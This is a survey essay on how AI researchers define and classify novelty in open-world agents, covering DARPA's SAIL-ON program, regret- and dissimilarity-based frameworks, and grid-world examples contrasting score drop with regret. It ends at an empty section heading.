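# Relevant and irrelevant novelty: which changes an open-world agent should notice

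## What open-world novelty is and why relevance became a question

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Designers have mostly built agents for closed worlds, where they know beforehand every kind of object, rule and event that bears on the task. In an open world, they don't know all of these beforehand, and new things appear or old things start behaving differently. An open-world agent can keep doing its job when this happens. Researchers use the word "novelty" for a sudden, unannounced and lasting change to an agent's environment that its designers did not prepare it for.

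Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, gives the example of an unmanned underwater vehicle that was designed for coastal water but strays into a different region. Unfamiliar kelp fouls its propellers, strong currents drag it off course, and new chemical reactions near a volcanic vent degrade its batteries. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, is one possible remedy, but Langley points out that it needs millions of repeated runs, which a vehicle already at sea cannot make.

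Novelty is both sudden and lasting, which distinguishes it from two older topics in machine learning, anomalies and concept drift. In *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, Holder, Eaves and colleagues describe an anomaly as an isolated outlier that differs from the data both before and after it. Concept drift lasts, but it usually develops gradually, which leaves time to collect new data and retrain.

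### The SAIL-ON program

Much of the work on this problem comes from Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), a research program that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, announced in February 2019. In the announcement, *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), program manager Ted Senator asked readers to imagine the rules of chess changing in the middle of a game. The board might grow, rooks might start moving like bishops, or the aim might become to capture all the opponent's pawns. In the first two cases the player still wants checkmate, so the change can be judged by how it affects winning. Changing the aim is a different problem because it replaces the standard used to judge the change.

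SAIL-ON ran until 2023. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten teams designed agents and six teams designed the tests, with a firewall between the two groups. Before SAIL-ON, the same people had often built both the agent and the surprises meant to test it, so they knew in advance what the agent would face. Each SAIL-ON agent also had to work in several domains, which made it harder to tune the agent for a single game. Because of the secrecy, peer reviewers found the results difficult to verify.

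In a trial, the agent worked through a series of ordinary instances, such as games. At some point that the agent did not know in advance, the evaluators introduced a novelty, which then stayed in place. They compared the agent's scores with those of a baseline agent, a competent agent with no machinery for handling novelty, that went through the same series. DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), had already included plans for separate measures of identifying a change and responding to it, so an agent could do well at one and badly at the other.

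The teams also drew up a catalogue of the kinds of novelty an agent might meet. It went through several revisions and ended with eight types, which Holder and colleagues illustrate from chess:

| Type of novelty | Example in chess |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board gains extra columns |
| Agents | The opponent adopts a new opening strategy |
| Actions | The opponent takes more time over each move |
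| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | Capturing a piece also costs the capturer a piece |
| Environment | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
| Goals | A player wins by capturing one piece of each type |
| Events | Captured pieces return to the game after a delay |

By the end of the program each agent had to handle all eight types in three domains, plus a military one.

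In the CartPole test domain, the agent pushes a cart to keep the pole standing on it from falling. In the Angry Birds domain, the agent fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. Researchers use a version of the game called Science Birds, and *NovPhy* (2023), a testbed for physical reasoning, builds on it.

The third domain, Polycraft, is a modification of the block-building game Minecraft in which the agent's task is to make a pogo stick. Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues (2021) describe the recipe in *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds*. The agent breaks down trees for logs, turns logs into planks and planks into sticks, and combines planks and sticks into a tree tap. It places the tap beside a tree to get rubber, then combines the rubber with planks and sticks to make the pogo stick. Materials are limited, so wasting them early can make the goal impossible to reach.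 The full plan takes roughly 60 actions, according to *NovelCraft* (2022), a dataset made in the same world.

### Detecting, characterizing and accommodating a change

Researchers usually divide handling novelty into three steps. Detection is noticing that something has changed. Characterization is working out what has changed, such as whether there is a new object or a familiar object has a new property. Accommodation is adjusting behavior to the change. Senator described the same order in 2019 and added a fourth step, in which the system updates its model of the world.

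Muhammad and colleagues built an agent along these lines for the pogo-stick task. The agent predicts what it will observe next and compares the prediction with what it observes. If an axe appears for the first time, the agent detects the novelty as a mismatch between the two. It then characterizes the axe by reasoning from its stored rules. Only material objects have locations in this world, so the axe must be a material object, and the agent can therefore probably break it or pick it up. But nothing in the agent's knowledge implies that an axe can break materials that are otherwise unbreakable. To learn that, the agent has to experiment or ask someone.

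In this scheme, the agent judges relevance only after it has spent effort noticing and describing a novelty. Muhammad and colleagues have the agent decide during accommodation whether the novelty is beneficial, detrimental or irrelevant to its task, and then use it, work around it or avoid it.

### Does a harmless change count as novelty?

Researchers have not settled on an answer, and their definitions of novelty differ on this point. DARPA's call for proposals used "novelty" for situations that violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment or their interactions, without mentioning whether the violation harms the agent. In *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), Kejriwal and Thomas, who built SAIL-ON's Monopoly tests, call this a good definition that covers "a very broad space of novelties", and they illustrate its breadth with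 two cases.

In Monopoly, a player may build houses on a property only after buying every property of the same color. Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties, are the only blue ones. If an evaluator recolors only Boardwalk lime green, a color found nowhere else on the board, each of the two becomes its own color group, and whoever buys either can start building on it at once. A player who understands the game will try to take advantage of this quickly. If the evaluator recolors both properties lime green, they still form a pair, and an agent that ignores the change plays as well as before, provided its code can handle an unknown color. Both changes break an assumption about the board, but only the first affects who wins.

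Langley's definition excludes the second recoloring. In his version of the problem, an agent has limited experience of an environment where "sudden, unannounced changes degrade performance", and must find out when the changes happened and what revised expertise would restore acceptable performance. The 2025 introduction by Holder and colleagues, which Langley co-wrote, also characterizes open-world AI by changes that degrade an agent's performance. This gives the agent something definite to recover, but it has some odd consequences. An agent that ignores the new axe in Polycraft can still make its pogo stick in the old way, so on a strict reading the axe falls outside the problem, although a good agent would pick it up. The table above also includes an opponent who takes longer over each move, and it is hard to see how that would make a chess program lose any games.

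SAIL-ON's evaluators found that some agents were resilient to a novelty without adapting, because how they worked did not depend on the detail that had changed. If a change counts as a novelty only when it hurts an agent's performance, then the same change can be a novelty for one agent but not another.

The smart-home paper has the same lead author as the 2025 introduction but defines novelty differently. Holder and colleagues define it as a "sudden, unannounced, and persistent change" in the entities of an environment, covering their classes, attributes, actions, interactions, goals and behaviors. They present this as SAIL-ON's own definition, and it includes no condition on performance. Their system has to recognize what a resident is doing, such as cooking or sleeping, from sensors around the house. In one of their novelties, between 5 and 30 extra sensors become active. A recognizer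 trained without those sensors can keep using its old model with no loss of performance, though it might do better if it retrained on the additional readings. The change still counts as a novelty under the smart-home definition. They call novelties that leave task performance unaffected "nuisance novelties", but other authors use that phrase in a different sense.

Work outside SAIL-ON divides in much the same way. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation, defines novelty as a sudden change, previously unseen and impossible to anticipate, that turns one environment or task into another. The definition does not mention performance. One of its examples is a commuter whose usual route is no worse than before, but who could save time on another route because a slow intersection there has become quicker. The commuter will not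 find this out without trying the other route.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *When Successful Strategies Fail*. They study language models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, and they count a change as a novelty only if it invalidates an assumption behind a previously successful strategy while leaving the task unchanged and solvable. For instance, if a successful run saved its output to a certain folder, the novelty might be that the folder no longer accepts new files. Because the test excludes changes that leave the strategy intact, every novelty in it is relevant, at least to the strategy the testers started from.

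Whether an agent has made a mistake depends on how novelty is defined. An agent that stays silent when both Monopoly properties turn green has missed a novelty if any change counts. If only harmful changes count, it was right to stay silent, and an agent that raised the alarm would be wrong. "Harmful" also needs a definition, since a researcher can measure harm as a drop from the old score or as regret, the gap between an agent's score and the best score available in the changed environment.

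### Novel to whom?

Researchers also disagree about what novelty depends on. Muhammad and colleagues define it relative to an agent's cognition and past experience. Something is novel to an agent if the agent can neither recall encountering it nor derive it from what it knows. An agent that has never seen an axe will not find one novel if it can put the idea together from things it has seen. If an agent saw an axe yesterday but kept no memory of it, the axe will be novel to it again today, even if an observer would expect otherwise.

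In *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) treat novelty as a difference between two environments that holds at all times, regardless of what any agent has experienced. They write such differences in a formal language modelled on those used in automated planning, and sort them into two groups. R-transformations change the environment's dynamics, meaning what can happen in it and with what effects. T-transformations change the process that generates scenarios, including the starting conditions and the function that scores performance.

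The agent-based notion lets an evaluator assess how well prepared a particular agent was for what it met. Comparing two agents on the same novelty is harder, because, as Molineaux and colleagues argue, the novelty is the same for both only if their earlier experiences were identical. With the environment-based notion, an evaluator can compare agents of any design by putting them all through the same pair of environments, but the change may not be new to any of them.

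Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024) combine the two in *NovelGym*, a grid-based testbed. They describe changes as transformations of the environment, then ask which of them are novel to a given agent. Flipping the layout of a room is novel to an agent that assumes a particular floor plan, but may not be to one that navigates with a laser range sensor. To control for such differences, they advise comparing a novelty-aware agent with an ordinary agent of similar abilities.

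Neither notion is enough to establish relevance, which also depends on the task. Goel and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. The height of a lamp is a novel concept for the robot but is irrelevant to cleaning the floor.

SAIL-ON gives some reason to doubt that the robot should notice the lamp anyway. Holder and colleagues report that how well agents coped with novelty did not directly depend on how accurately they detected it, and that detection and accommodation compete for an agent's resources. But a robot that has not registered a change cannot easily judge whether the change matters. Relevance also depends on which goal is used to judge it. Suppose the robot's stated objective, the score it works toward, counts only the dust it picks up, while its owner also wants the furniture to stay upright. A taller lamp that topples more easily makes no difference to the score,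 but the owner would still want the robot to steer around it.

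## Novelty defined by dissimilarity and regret

*Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) sets out a formal framework meant to cover all of these definitions. Its authors came from several research groups and include Holder, who led the smart-home study. The paper starts from three cases: a noticeable change that does not affect an agent's performance, a change that affects performance but that the agent cannot perceive directly, and a sensor error that makes an unchanged world look different. Under a single definition, each case is either a novelty or not, but the framework gives each its own name, based on where the novelty appears and how much it harms the agent's performance.

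The framework is a template in which a researcher fills in a set of spaces and functions for a given task, and each way of filling them in produces a different theory of novelty. The functions test whether a given state is novel, but they don't generate novelties. Boult and colleagues compare this to defining a shape by an equation, which is possible without a procedure for drawing the shape. They argue that a theory built on a list of possible transformations must be incomplete, because everything the list can produce forms a closed world.

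### The world, the observations and the agent

The framework's worked example is CartPole. A world state, w, is a list of numbers describing the parts of the environment that the researcher has chosen to represent. In CartPole, the list includes gravity (9.8), the length of the pole (1.0), the force of the agent's push (10) and any sideways force on the cart (normally 0).

The agent never has direct access to this list. A perceptual operator, P, turns each world state into an observation, x, which usually contains less information. The CartPole agent receives only four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It cannot observe gravity or the pole's length directly, though it might infer them from how the pole moves. P includes the sensors and any processing of their data before it reaches the agent, and Boult and colleagues treat all of this as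 external to the agent.

The agent has an internal state. A recognition function, f, takes the latest observation and the current internal state, and returns a new internal state and an action. Some internal states may indicate novelty. An agent without such states cannot report novelty, however well it copes with it.

Finally, the experience tensor, E, records every world state the agent has been through, whether or not the agent remembers it. In this framework, the forgotten axe that Muhammad and colleagues would call novel is therefore not new in the world.

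### How different is different enough?

To decide whether a state is new, an evaluator has to measure how much it differs from earlier ones. Boult and colleagues use two dissimilarity functions. World dissimilarity, D_w, compares complete world states. Observation dissimilarity, D_o, first passes both states through the perceptual operator, so it compares only what the sensors deliver. Each function has its own threshold, δ_w for D_w and δ_o for D_o.

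A state w′ is a world novelty if

min D_w(w, w′) > δ_w, taking the minimum over every w in the record E.

In other words, even the most similar state in the agent's past differs from w′ by more than the threshold. Only an oracle, someone who knows the full truth about the world and the agent's history, can establish this. In a test, the evaluator is the oracle.

Observation novelty has the same definition, with D_o and δ_o in place of D_w and δ_w. Either kind of novelty can occur without the other. For example, a transmission glitch can make a scene the agent has watched for an hour look unlike anything in its record, although nothing in the scene has moved.

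Agent novelty occurs when the agent cannot match an observation to any of its internal states, or when it moves into a state reserved for new things. If the agent confidently mistakes an unfamiliar object for a familiar one, there is no agent novelty.

### Regret and the subtypes

Boult and colleagues point out that not all novel states "are of interest or present a risk to the agent". They identify those that do by calculating three versions of regret for single actions. World regret takes into account the complete state of the world. Observation regret compares an action with the best an agent could do with the same observations. Agent regret can be higher than observation regret if the agent makes poor use of what it sees.

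Suppose an invisible pendulum hangs above the pole in CartPole and sometimes hits it. An agent that makes the best choice it can from its four readings has no observation regret. It can still have world regret, because someone who could see the pendulum might have moved the cart out of the way.

Combining the kinds of novelty with regret gives a set of subtypes. All the examples below except the pendulum come from two later papers that apply the framework to more everyday cases. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2021) covers programs that transcribe handwritten pages. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2022) covers programs that label what people are doing in videos.

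| Subtype | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | New in the world, in the observations and to the agent | A video program correctly flags its first clip of someone blow-drying hair |
| Imperceptible | New in the world but not in the observations | The paper of a document has an unfamiliar microscopic composition, which the camera cannot record |
| Faux | Not new in the world, but new in the observations or to the agent | Camera noise makes the image of an ordinary page look unfamiliar |
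| Ignored | New in the world or in the observations, but not to the agent | A video program sees someone ironing their hair and registers only brushing |
| Managed | New in the world, with minimal regret | A page is in a new language but uses familiar characters, so the program transcribes it as accurately as before |
| Nuisance | World regret and observation regret significantly disagree | The invisible pendulum hits the pole |

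These labels overlap. For instance, a novelty can be both imperceptible and managed. An agent may ignore every novelty it meets and still perform well, so "ignored" is not a criticism.

Boult and colleagues apply the nuisance label less neatly than its definition suggests. When they tabulate the combinations, they give each regret its own cutoff and apply the label if only one regret exceeds its cutoff. If both do, the label doesn't apply, however far apart the regrets are. The label can also apply to a state that is not novel in any of the three senses, which is odd for something defined as a kind of novelty.

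### What happened in CartPole

The agent in the CartPole experiments simulates pushing the cart left and pushing it right, then picks the push that should leave the pole closer to upright. This makes it nearly optimal in the ordinary version of the task. The agent is non-adaptive, meaning its simulation keeps using the old values for gravity and everything else even after they change.

Dissimilarity is measured by prediction error, because the plain distance between two lists of numbers depends on the choice of units and ignores how much each number affects the pole's motion. An agent that is optimal in the old world acts in the new one. At each step, the evaluator calculates where the agent's push would have taken the cart and pole under the old physics and where it takes them under the new physics. The dissimilarity is the average squared difference between the two. Two states from the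 same world always have a dissimilarity of zero, even if the pole starts at a different angle. The measure is not symmetric, because the agent is optimal only for the old world.

Boult and colleagues varied the strength of the agent's push and the sideways force on the cart. In both cases dissimilarity grew with the size of the change, so the changes were detectable in principle. To their surprise, reasonable changes to gravity, pole length or push strength made no difference to the agent's score, even though its simulations were now wrong. But a sideways force lowered the score, and a stronger one lowered it more.

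The likely reason is that the agent has only two options, so it doesn't need an accurate simulation as long as it ranks left and right correctly. A leaning pole falls faster under stronger gravity, but pushing left is usually still the best response when the pole leans left. A steady sideways force can change which push is better, and this is how Boult and colleagues explain the lower score.

They then turn this into a general test, using the regret of the old agent in the new world. For an action a taken after an observation x, regret is

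R(x, a) = ℓ(x, a) − ℓ(x, a_best).

Here ℓ is the loss, which is 1 if the pole tips more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves its track in the next time steps, and 0 otherwise. The action a_best is the best one available given the same observation. To test a novelty, an evaluator puts in a_old, the action chosen by an agent that was optimal before the change. (Boult and colleagues use the same symbol for a_old and a_best. Read literally, that would make regret zero every time, so the two have to be different actions.)

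They conclude that a novelty with zero regret does not affect task performance, so a near-optimal agent can ignore it. When regret is positive, the agent can improve by updating its model of the world.

### The pole that falls whatever the agent does

One case in the same experiments breaks this rule. The agent pushes with a force of 10, so it cannot counteract a sideways force greater than 10, and the pole will fall even if every action is optimal. The old agent's push and the best available push both end in a fall, so each has a loss of 1, and regret is 1 − 1 = 0.

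| Change | Loss of the old action | Loss of the best action | Regret | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately stronger gravity | 0 | 0 | 0 | Same as before |
| Moderate sideways force, at a step where the old agent pushes the wrong way and loses the pole | 1 | 0 | 1 | Lower |
| Sideways force above 10, once a fall is unavoidable | 1 | 1 | 0 | Collapses |

Under the zero-regret rule, the last change does not affect performance, even though the agent has gone from keeping the pole up to dropping it every time. The best agent might keep the pole up a few steps longer than the old one, and a loss computed only one step ahead could count those steps as regret, but that regret would be small compared with the drop in score. The same thing happens if the agent's push becomes too weak to counter gravity, or so strong that a single push tips the pole past its limit.

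Both losses in the formula are measured in the changed world. The formula does not include the agent's earlier performance, so it cannot detect a drop in the best achievable score. For CartPole, Boult and colleagues plotted the agent's average score rather than its regret. The two measures lead to the same conclusion as long as the best achievable score stays the same, which is true for moderate changes but not for extreme ones.

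Their conclusion is partly right. An agent that can only push left or right loses nothing by ignoring a force it cannot resist, since noticing the force would not give it a better move. But that is because the agent has too little control left, not because the change is harmless. Anyone relying on the pole staying up would want to know about it.

*NovGrid* (2022), a testbed built on simple grid worlds, sorts novelties by how they change the length of the best solution, a comparison that the regret formula leaves out. A "barrier" makes the best solution longer, as when a door that needed one key now needs two. A "shortcut" makes it shorter, and a "delta" leaves its length the same. These labels describe how the task has changed, whereas the regret-based subtypes also depend on what an agent does.

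### The task comes in twice

Regret depends on the task because the loss does. Dissimilarity also depends on the task. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2021), a preprint of the theory, allows zero dissimilarity between items that are "identical in terms of the task", even if they are distinct in the world. If a researcher uses this option, a change with no bearing on the task never crosses the dissimilarity threshold, so it doesn't count as a novelty and its regret isn't considered.

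In the earlier Monopoly example, an evaluator turns both blue properties green. If the dissimilarity function compares colors, this change is a world novelty, and because it causes no regret, it is a managed one. The change is not a novelty if the function compares only the legal moves and the rewards they bring, since dissimilarity is then zero. The board and the scores are the same in both cases, so the classification depends only on which dissimilarity function the evaluator chose before the game.

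The conference version of the theory is narrower. Boult and colleagues allow zero dissimilarity there for states that are identical in terms of the task "and hidden variables", so a change in a hidden variable can still count even if it has not yet affected the task. Their CartPole measure fits this reading because it is based on how well the old agent predicts motion, not on how well it scores. Changed gravity therefore counts as a novelty even though the agent balances the pole as well as before.

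Researchers can also filter by task before they measure anything, because the definition of the world space allows them to limit it to the part of the world that is relevant to the task. CartPole's world state, for example, has no entry for the color of the cart, so repainting the cart cannot be a world novelty until someone adds that entry.

Requiring an agent to detect every novelty may therefore demand less than it seems to. If the evaluator has already used the task to decide which differences count as novelties, the agent needs to notice only the changes the evaluator thought might matter to get a perfect detection record.

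### What an agent can know at the time

Boult and colleagues warn about each of these uses of the task. For regret, they warn that nobody can know the risk of an unknown state until it becomes known, so regret is scored after the agent has acted. Only an oracle can compute world regret. An agent can estimate its own regret, especially if it later learns what the right action was, but the estimate may still mislead it, because the best decision on limited data sometimes turns out badly and the agent may then record regret where there should be none.

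This means an evaluator can use the zero-regret rule after a trial to identify which novelties the agent was right to ignore, but during the trial the agent can only predict whether regret will be zero. The agent may be basing that prediction on a model of the world that the novelty has just made wrong.

In their other warning, about dissimilarity, the authors advise care in deciding beforehand what matters to a task, because novel states may affect it in unpredictable ways. This is sensible, but the framework requires researchers to write a task-dependent dissimilarity function, and anyone who writes one before a test has to decide in advance what matters to the task.

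In *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D*, Boult, Windesheim, Holder and colleagues (2022) say that the earlier version of the theory was too imprecise to put into operation, ignored random variation, and offered no way to set the thresholds. Their new test takes place in a simulated three-dimensional room where balls fly around the cart. To measure normal variation, they ran 3,000 ordinary trials and recorded 64 quantities, including positions, speeds and prediction errors, over the first 40 steps of each. For each quantity, they fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the 100 most extreme readings. New readings that would be very unusual under these distributions count as evidence of novelty.

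They also define agent regret differently, as 1 minus the share of the time that the pole stays balanced. This is a failure rate, because it does not compare the agent's action with the best available one. If the doomed pole falls almost at once, the failure rate is close to 1, while regret in the original sense is zero. However, an agent that played badly and one that had no chance can have the same failure rate. Boult and Scheirer (2024) later expanded the theory into an edited book, *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*.

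### The meanings of "nuisance novelty"

Boult and colleagues define a nuisance novelty as one on which world regret and observation regret disagree. They advise evaluators to avoid such novelties or at least account for them in their metrics. Otherwise an agent can lose marks for failing to act on information it never had.

Whether a change is a nuisance in this sense can depend entirely on how the evaluator scores the agent. Boult and colleagues imagine a second cart and pole that the agent cannot observe and that never touch the main ones. A change to the hidden pole is imperceptible and managed, because it does not affect world regret or observation regret. But if the evaluator also penalizes the agent for failing to report the change, world regret rises while observation regret stays the same, and the same change becomes an imperceptible nuisance novelty.

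Boult, Windesheim and colleagues base their later definition on this situation. In a "non-detection nuisance novelty", the agent's failure rate stays within two standard deviations of a baseline agent's normal average, while world regret moves more than two standard deviations from its own normal average. Their example is a change in the cart's color, which an agent that receives only positions and speeds cannot detect. In their experiments, every novelty in their "interactions" category was a nuisance novelty. They suspect that their system missed these because it pooled its measurements of all the balls, and they conclude that it can be useful to monitor things that don't seem to matter to the task.

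In the activity-recognition paper, Prijatelj and colleagues give the example of a camera that someone has knocked over. The video is rotated, but the people in it are doing familiar things. If the program keeps announcing new activities, the researchers say, world regret is low while the program's own regret is high, so the rotation is a nuisance novelty. This definition is looser because it covers disagreement between any two measures of regret, not only between world and observation regret.

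It is also hard to see why world regret would be low. The authors measure it by comparing the program's labels with the true ones, and a program that calls familiar activities new gets its labels wrong. They refer to the "desired" world regret, which makes sense if they mean the regret of a program that handles rotation correctly. The handwriting paper has a similar problem. Its example of a nuisance novelty is a stain that a program keeps misreading as a character. Its authors say the stain has little bearing on the world, but the misreading raises the program's error rate, which is one of their suggested measures of world regret.

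The activity-recognition paper also uses "nuisance novelty" more broadly, for anything new that is irrelevant to the correct answer. For example, someone dancing in a shirt of a color the program has never seen is still dancing. Such novelty can still make a program less accurate. The paper tested two leading recognition models on familiar videos altered in six ways that were absent from their training, including rotation, blur and inverted colors. Both models became less accurate, especially on rotated and color-inverted videos, although blur barely affected the better of the two. The correct labels had not changed, but these were relevant novelties if relevance is judged by the drop in performance.

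Other researchers, like those in the smart-home study, use "nuisance novelty" for changes that have no effect on the task. Goel and colleagues define it as novelty that affects neither the agent's task nor its representation of the world. They distinguish it from detrimental novelties, such as a tree that the agent can now break only with an axe, and beneficial ones, which help the agent do its task more efficiently. Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues test a planning agent in a military flight simulator in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (2023). They write in the first version that a novelty affecting no outcome of the system is a nuisance novelty and does not have to be addressed. The discussion of related work in a later version, published in 2024, does not include this sentence.

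Whether an agent should ignore nuisance novelties depends on what "nuisance" means. Ignoring them is reasonable if they affect nothing, but it would be bad advice for nuisance novelties as Boult and colleagues define them, which involve significant regret on at least one measure. The invisible pendulum is a nuisance in their sense, and it can knock the pole over. Definitions that require "no effect" also differ in whether they mean no effect on the task or, more strictly, no effect on any outcome of the system. The vacuum cleaner's unstable lamp meets only the first condition, because it affects an outcome of the system but not the task.

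## Different ways a change can affect performance

Whether a change has "no effect on the task" depends on which scores a researcher compares. A researcher can measure the drop in the agent's score or its regret, or can leave the agent out and compare the best available score before and after the change. A change can affect some of these measures without affecting others.

### Four changes to one grid

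Imagine an agent that crosses a grid of squares to reach a goal. It starts with 100 points and loses one for every time step. Its route is ten squares long and passes a yellow key, which opens a locked door on the way. The agent finishes with 90 points, and no other route does better. Now suppose one of these things happens:

- Someone repaints the walls. The agent takes no notice of wall color, so it still scores 90.
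- Someone swaps the keys, so that the door opens only with a blue key, which lies just as close. An agent that took the blue key would still score 90. The old agent stands at the door with the yellow key until its points run out.
- Someone adds a new, unlocked door that shortens the route to four squares. Going through it would be worth 96 points, but the agent keeps to its old route and scores 90.
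- Mud covers every route, and each square now takes three time steps to cross. The ten squares cost 30 points, so the agent scores 70, and no other route does better.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. In the table, the old policy is the one the agent had before the change. The drop is how far the change lowers its score, and regret is how far the new score is below the best one now possible. (Boult and colleagues calculate regret for single actions, but the comparison also works for a whole run.)

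| Change | Old policy's score | Best possible score | Drop | Regret | Change in best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repainted walls | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swapped keys | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| New short door | 90 | 96 | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| Mud on every route | 70 | 70 | 20 | 0 | −20 |

A change is relevant by a given comparison if its number in that column is not zero. Repainting the walls is irrelevant by every comparison. Swapping the keys is relevant by drop and regret but not by best score, because the task is no harder for an agent that knows which key to take. The short door is relevant by regret and best score but causes no drop. The mud is relevant by drop and best score but causes no regret, because no other policy would do better.

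If the old policy was the best one before the change, the numbers are linked by a simple formula:

regret = drop + change in best score.

For the mud, this gives 20 − 20 = 0. The agent lost 20 points, but the best possible score fell by the same amount, so the agent has nothing to gain from learning. Much the same is true of the CartPole agent facing a sideways force it can't resist.

If the old policy was not the best one before the change, regret also includes that earlier shortfall. An agent that scored 80 when 90 was possible still has a regret of 10 after someone repaints the walls, even though the repainting doesn't affect its score. Positive regret therefore shows that the agent could do better, but not that the change is the reason.

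An agent deciding whether to look for a new route should consider regret, while someone waiting for the agent to arrive would care about the drop in performance.

### How the existing labels fit

You can find the best possible score in a grid this small by counting squares. In a realistic test nobody knows it, so researchers use the scores of the best agents available instead. In *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, Pinto, Renz and colleagues call a novelty a bonus if the best agents can score higher after it than a baseline agent scored before it. The novelty is a hazard if they can only score lower, and neutral if the scores are roughly equal.

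This is close to the change in best score, but it also depends on how good the baseline agent is. If the baseline agent had scored only 80 in the original grid, repainting the walls would count as a bonus, because the best agents would still score 90.

Muhammad and colleagues and Goel and colleagues label a novelty by what it does to a particular agent's task, while *NovGrid* uses the length of the best solution. Applied to the grid, the labels come out like this:

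| Change | Pinto and colleagues | Muhammad and colleagues | Goel and colleagues | *NovGrid* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repainted walls | Neutral | Irrelevant | Nuisance, if the agent does not represent wall color | Delta |
| Swapped keys | Neutral | Detrimental | Detrimental | Delta |
| New short door | Bonus | Beneficial | Beneficial | Shortcut |
| Mud on every route | Hazard | Detrimental | Detrimental | Barrier |

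The two ways of labeling changes differ mainly on the swapped keys. The swap is irrelevant, like the repainted walls, if labels are based on the best score, but relevant, like the mud, if they are based on the agent's own task.

The dissertation *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* uses a different criterion, describing nuisance novelties as those that do not affect the optimal solution. By that definition the mud is a nuisance, because the best route has not changed, even though an agent following it now loses 20 more points.

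Researchers do not always apply their own labels consistently. Goel and colleagues' nuisance novelties are not supposed to affect the agent's task, but one of them sometimes makes traders too busy to trade. In their version of the pogo-stick task, the agent has to trade platinum for titanium, so a busy trader can delay the agent.

An agent can easily miss a beneficial change because its old plan still works. Muhammad and colleagues give the example of a new kind of tree that yields more wood.

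Goel and colleagues tested something similar by adding a chest that contains every ingredient for a pogo stick. Two of their agents combine planning with learning and start learning only when an action fails. The chest caused no failures, so these agents never responded to it. Goel and colleagues conclude that the chest is not a novelty for these agents. This seems to conflict with their own definition of novelty, since the agents had never encountered the chest before.

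Two other agents kept learning by trial and error after the chest appeared. They became only about three time steps faster on average, although the chest should let an agent skip most of the gathering. An evaluator who treated these agents as the best available would greatly underestimate how much the chest could help.

### How a neutral change can ruin an agent

The best possible score can stay the same while the old way of reaching it stops working. *NovGrid* describes an experiment much like the swapped keys, in which an agent was trained by reinforcement learning in a six-by-six grid with two keys and one door. After 500,000 time steps, the researchers changed which key opened the door. This is a delta novelty, because the best solution is the same length as before.

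The agent's reward fell to about 0.05, barely above the zero that a random agent receives. One more episode of learning raised it to 0.22, but it took about 300,000 further time steps to level off at around 0.8, still below its level before the change. The agent had no special mechanism for handling novelty, so this result is a baseline for better designs. But although the agent had fully learned the original task, a change that made the task no harder still made almost everything it did useless.

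The same can happen outside grid worlds. Pinto and colleagues' Angry Birds scores imply that their baseline agents did much worse after one neutral novelty than before it.

Even a change that makes the task easier can hurt an agent that does not adapt. In another *NovGrid* novelty, each forward command moves the agent two squares instead of one. This is a shortcut because the agent can reach the goal in fewer steps, but the old policy may have trouble controlling the faster movement. In the grid example, that would raise the best possible score but lower the old policy's score.

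Some agents have the opposite problem and react too much. According to the dissertation, nuisance novelties can disrupt methods that look for changes in the environment without considering their impact. Such an agent might abandon a good route because the walls are a different color.

### Relevant, noticeable and controllable

In *Transforming Environments to Evaluate Agent Adaptation*, Dannenhauer, Reifsnyder and colleagues wanted to generate novelties automatically rather than rely on a person's idea of what might surprise an agent. Most random changes make poor tests. The agent's sensors may not detect the change, or the change may affect only a distant region that the agent never visits. An invisible event might also destroy the agent at once, so that it learns nothing about how to avoid the event next time. Dannenhauer and colleagues therefore look for changes that are "learnable", meaning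 relevant, noticeable and controllable.

The definitions of these conditions use a policy's expected performance, which is its average score over all possible chance outcomes. E(π, s) is the expected performance of policy π from starting state s in the original environment, and E′(π, s) is its expected performance from the same state in the changed environment.

A change is relevant if there is some policy π and some starting state s for which

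E(π, s) ≠ E′(π, s).

A change is noticeable if some policy leads to different experiences in the original and changed environments. More exactly, for some set of histories, an agent following the policy must almost always have a history from the set in the changed environment and almost never have one in the original. A history is a record of the agent's actions and observations over a fixed number of steps.

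A change is controllable if some new policy π′ does better in the changed environment than π\*, the policy that was optimal in the original:

E′(π′, s) > E′(π\*, s).

The formula in the paper differs from this in two ways. First, it requires π′ only to do at least as well as π\*. Since π\* does at least as well as itself, it would always qualify, and every change would be controllable. The accompanying text says "performs better", which must be the intended condition.

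The formula also has to hold from every starting state. This would be too strict once "at least as well" becomes "better", because in the swapped-keys example an agent that starts beyond the door has nothing to improve. A sensible reading is that π′ must never do worse than π\* and must do better from at least one starting state.

On that reading, controllability is the regret test applied to an agent that was optimal before the change. The swapped keys and the short door are controllable, while the repainted walls and the mud are not.

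### Policies that nobody would follow

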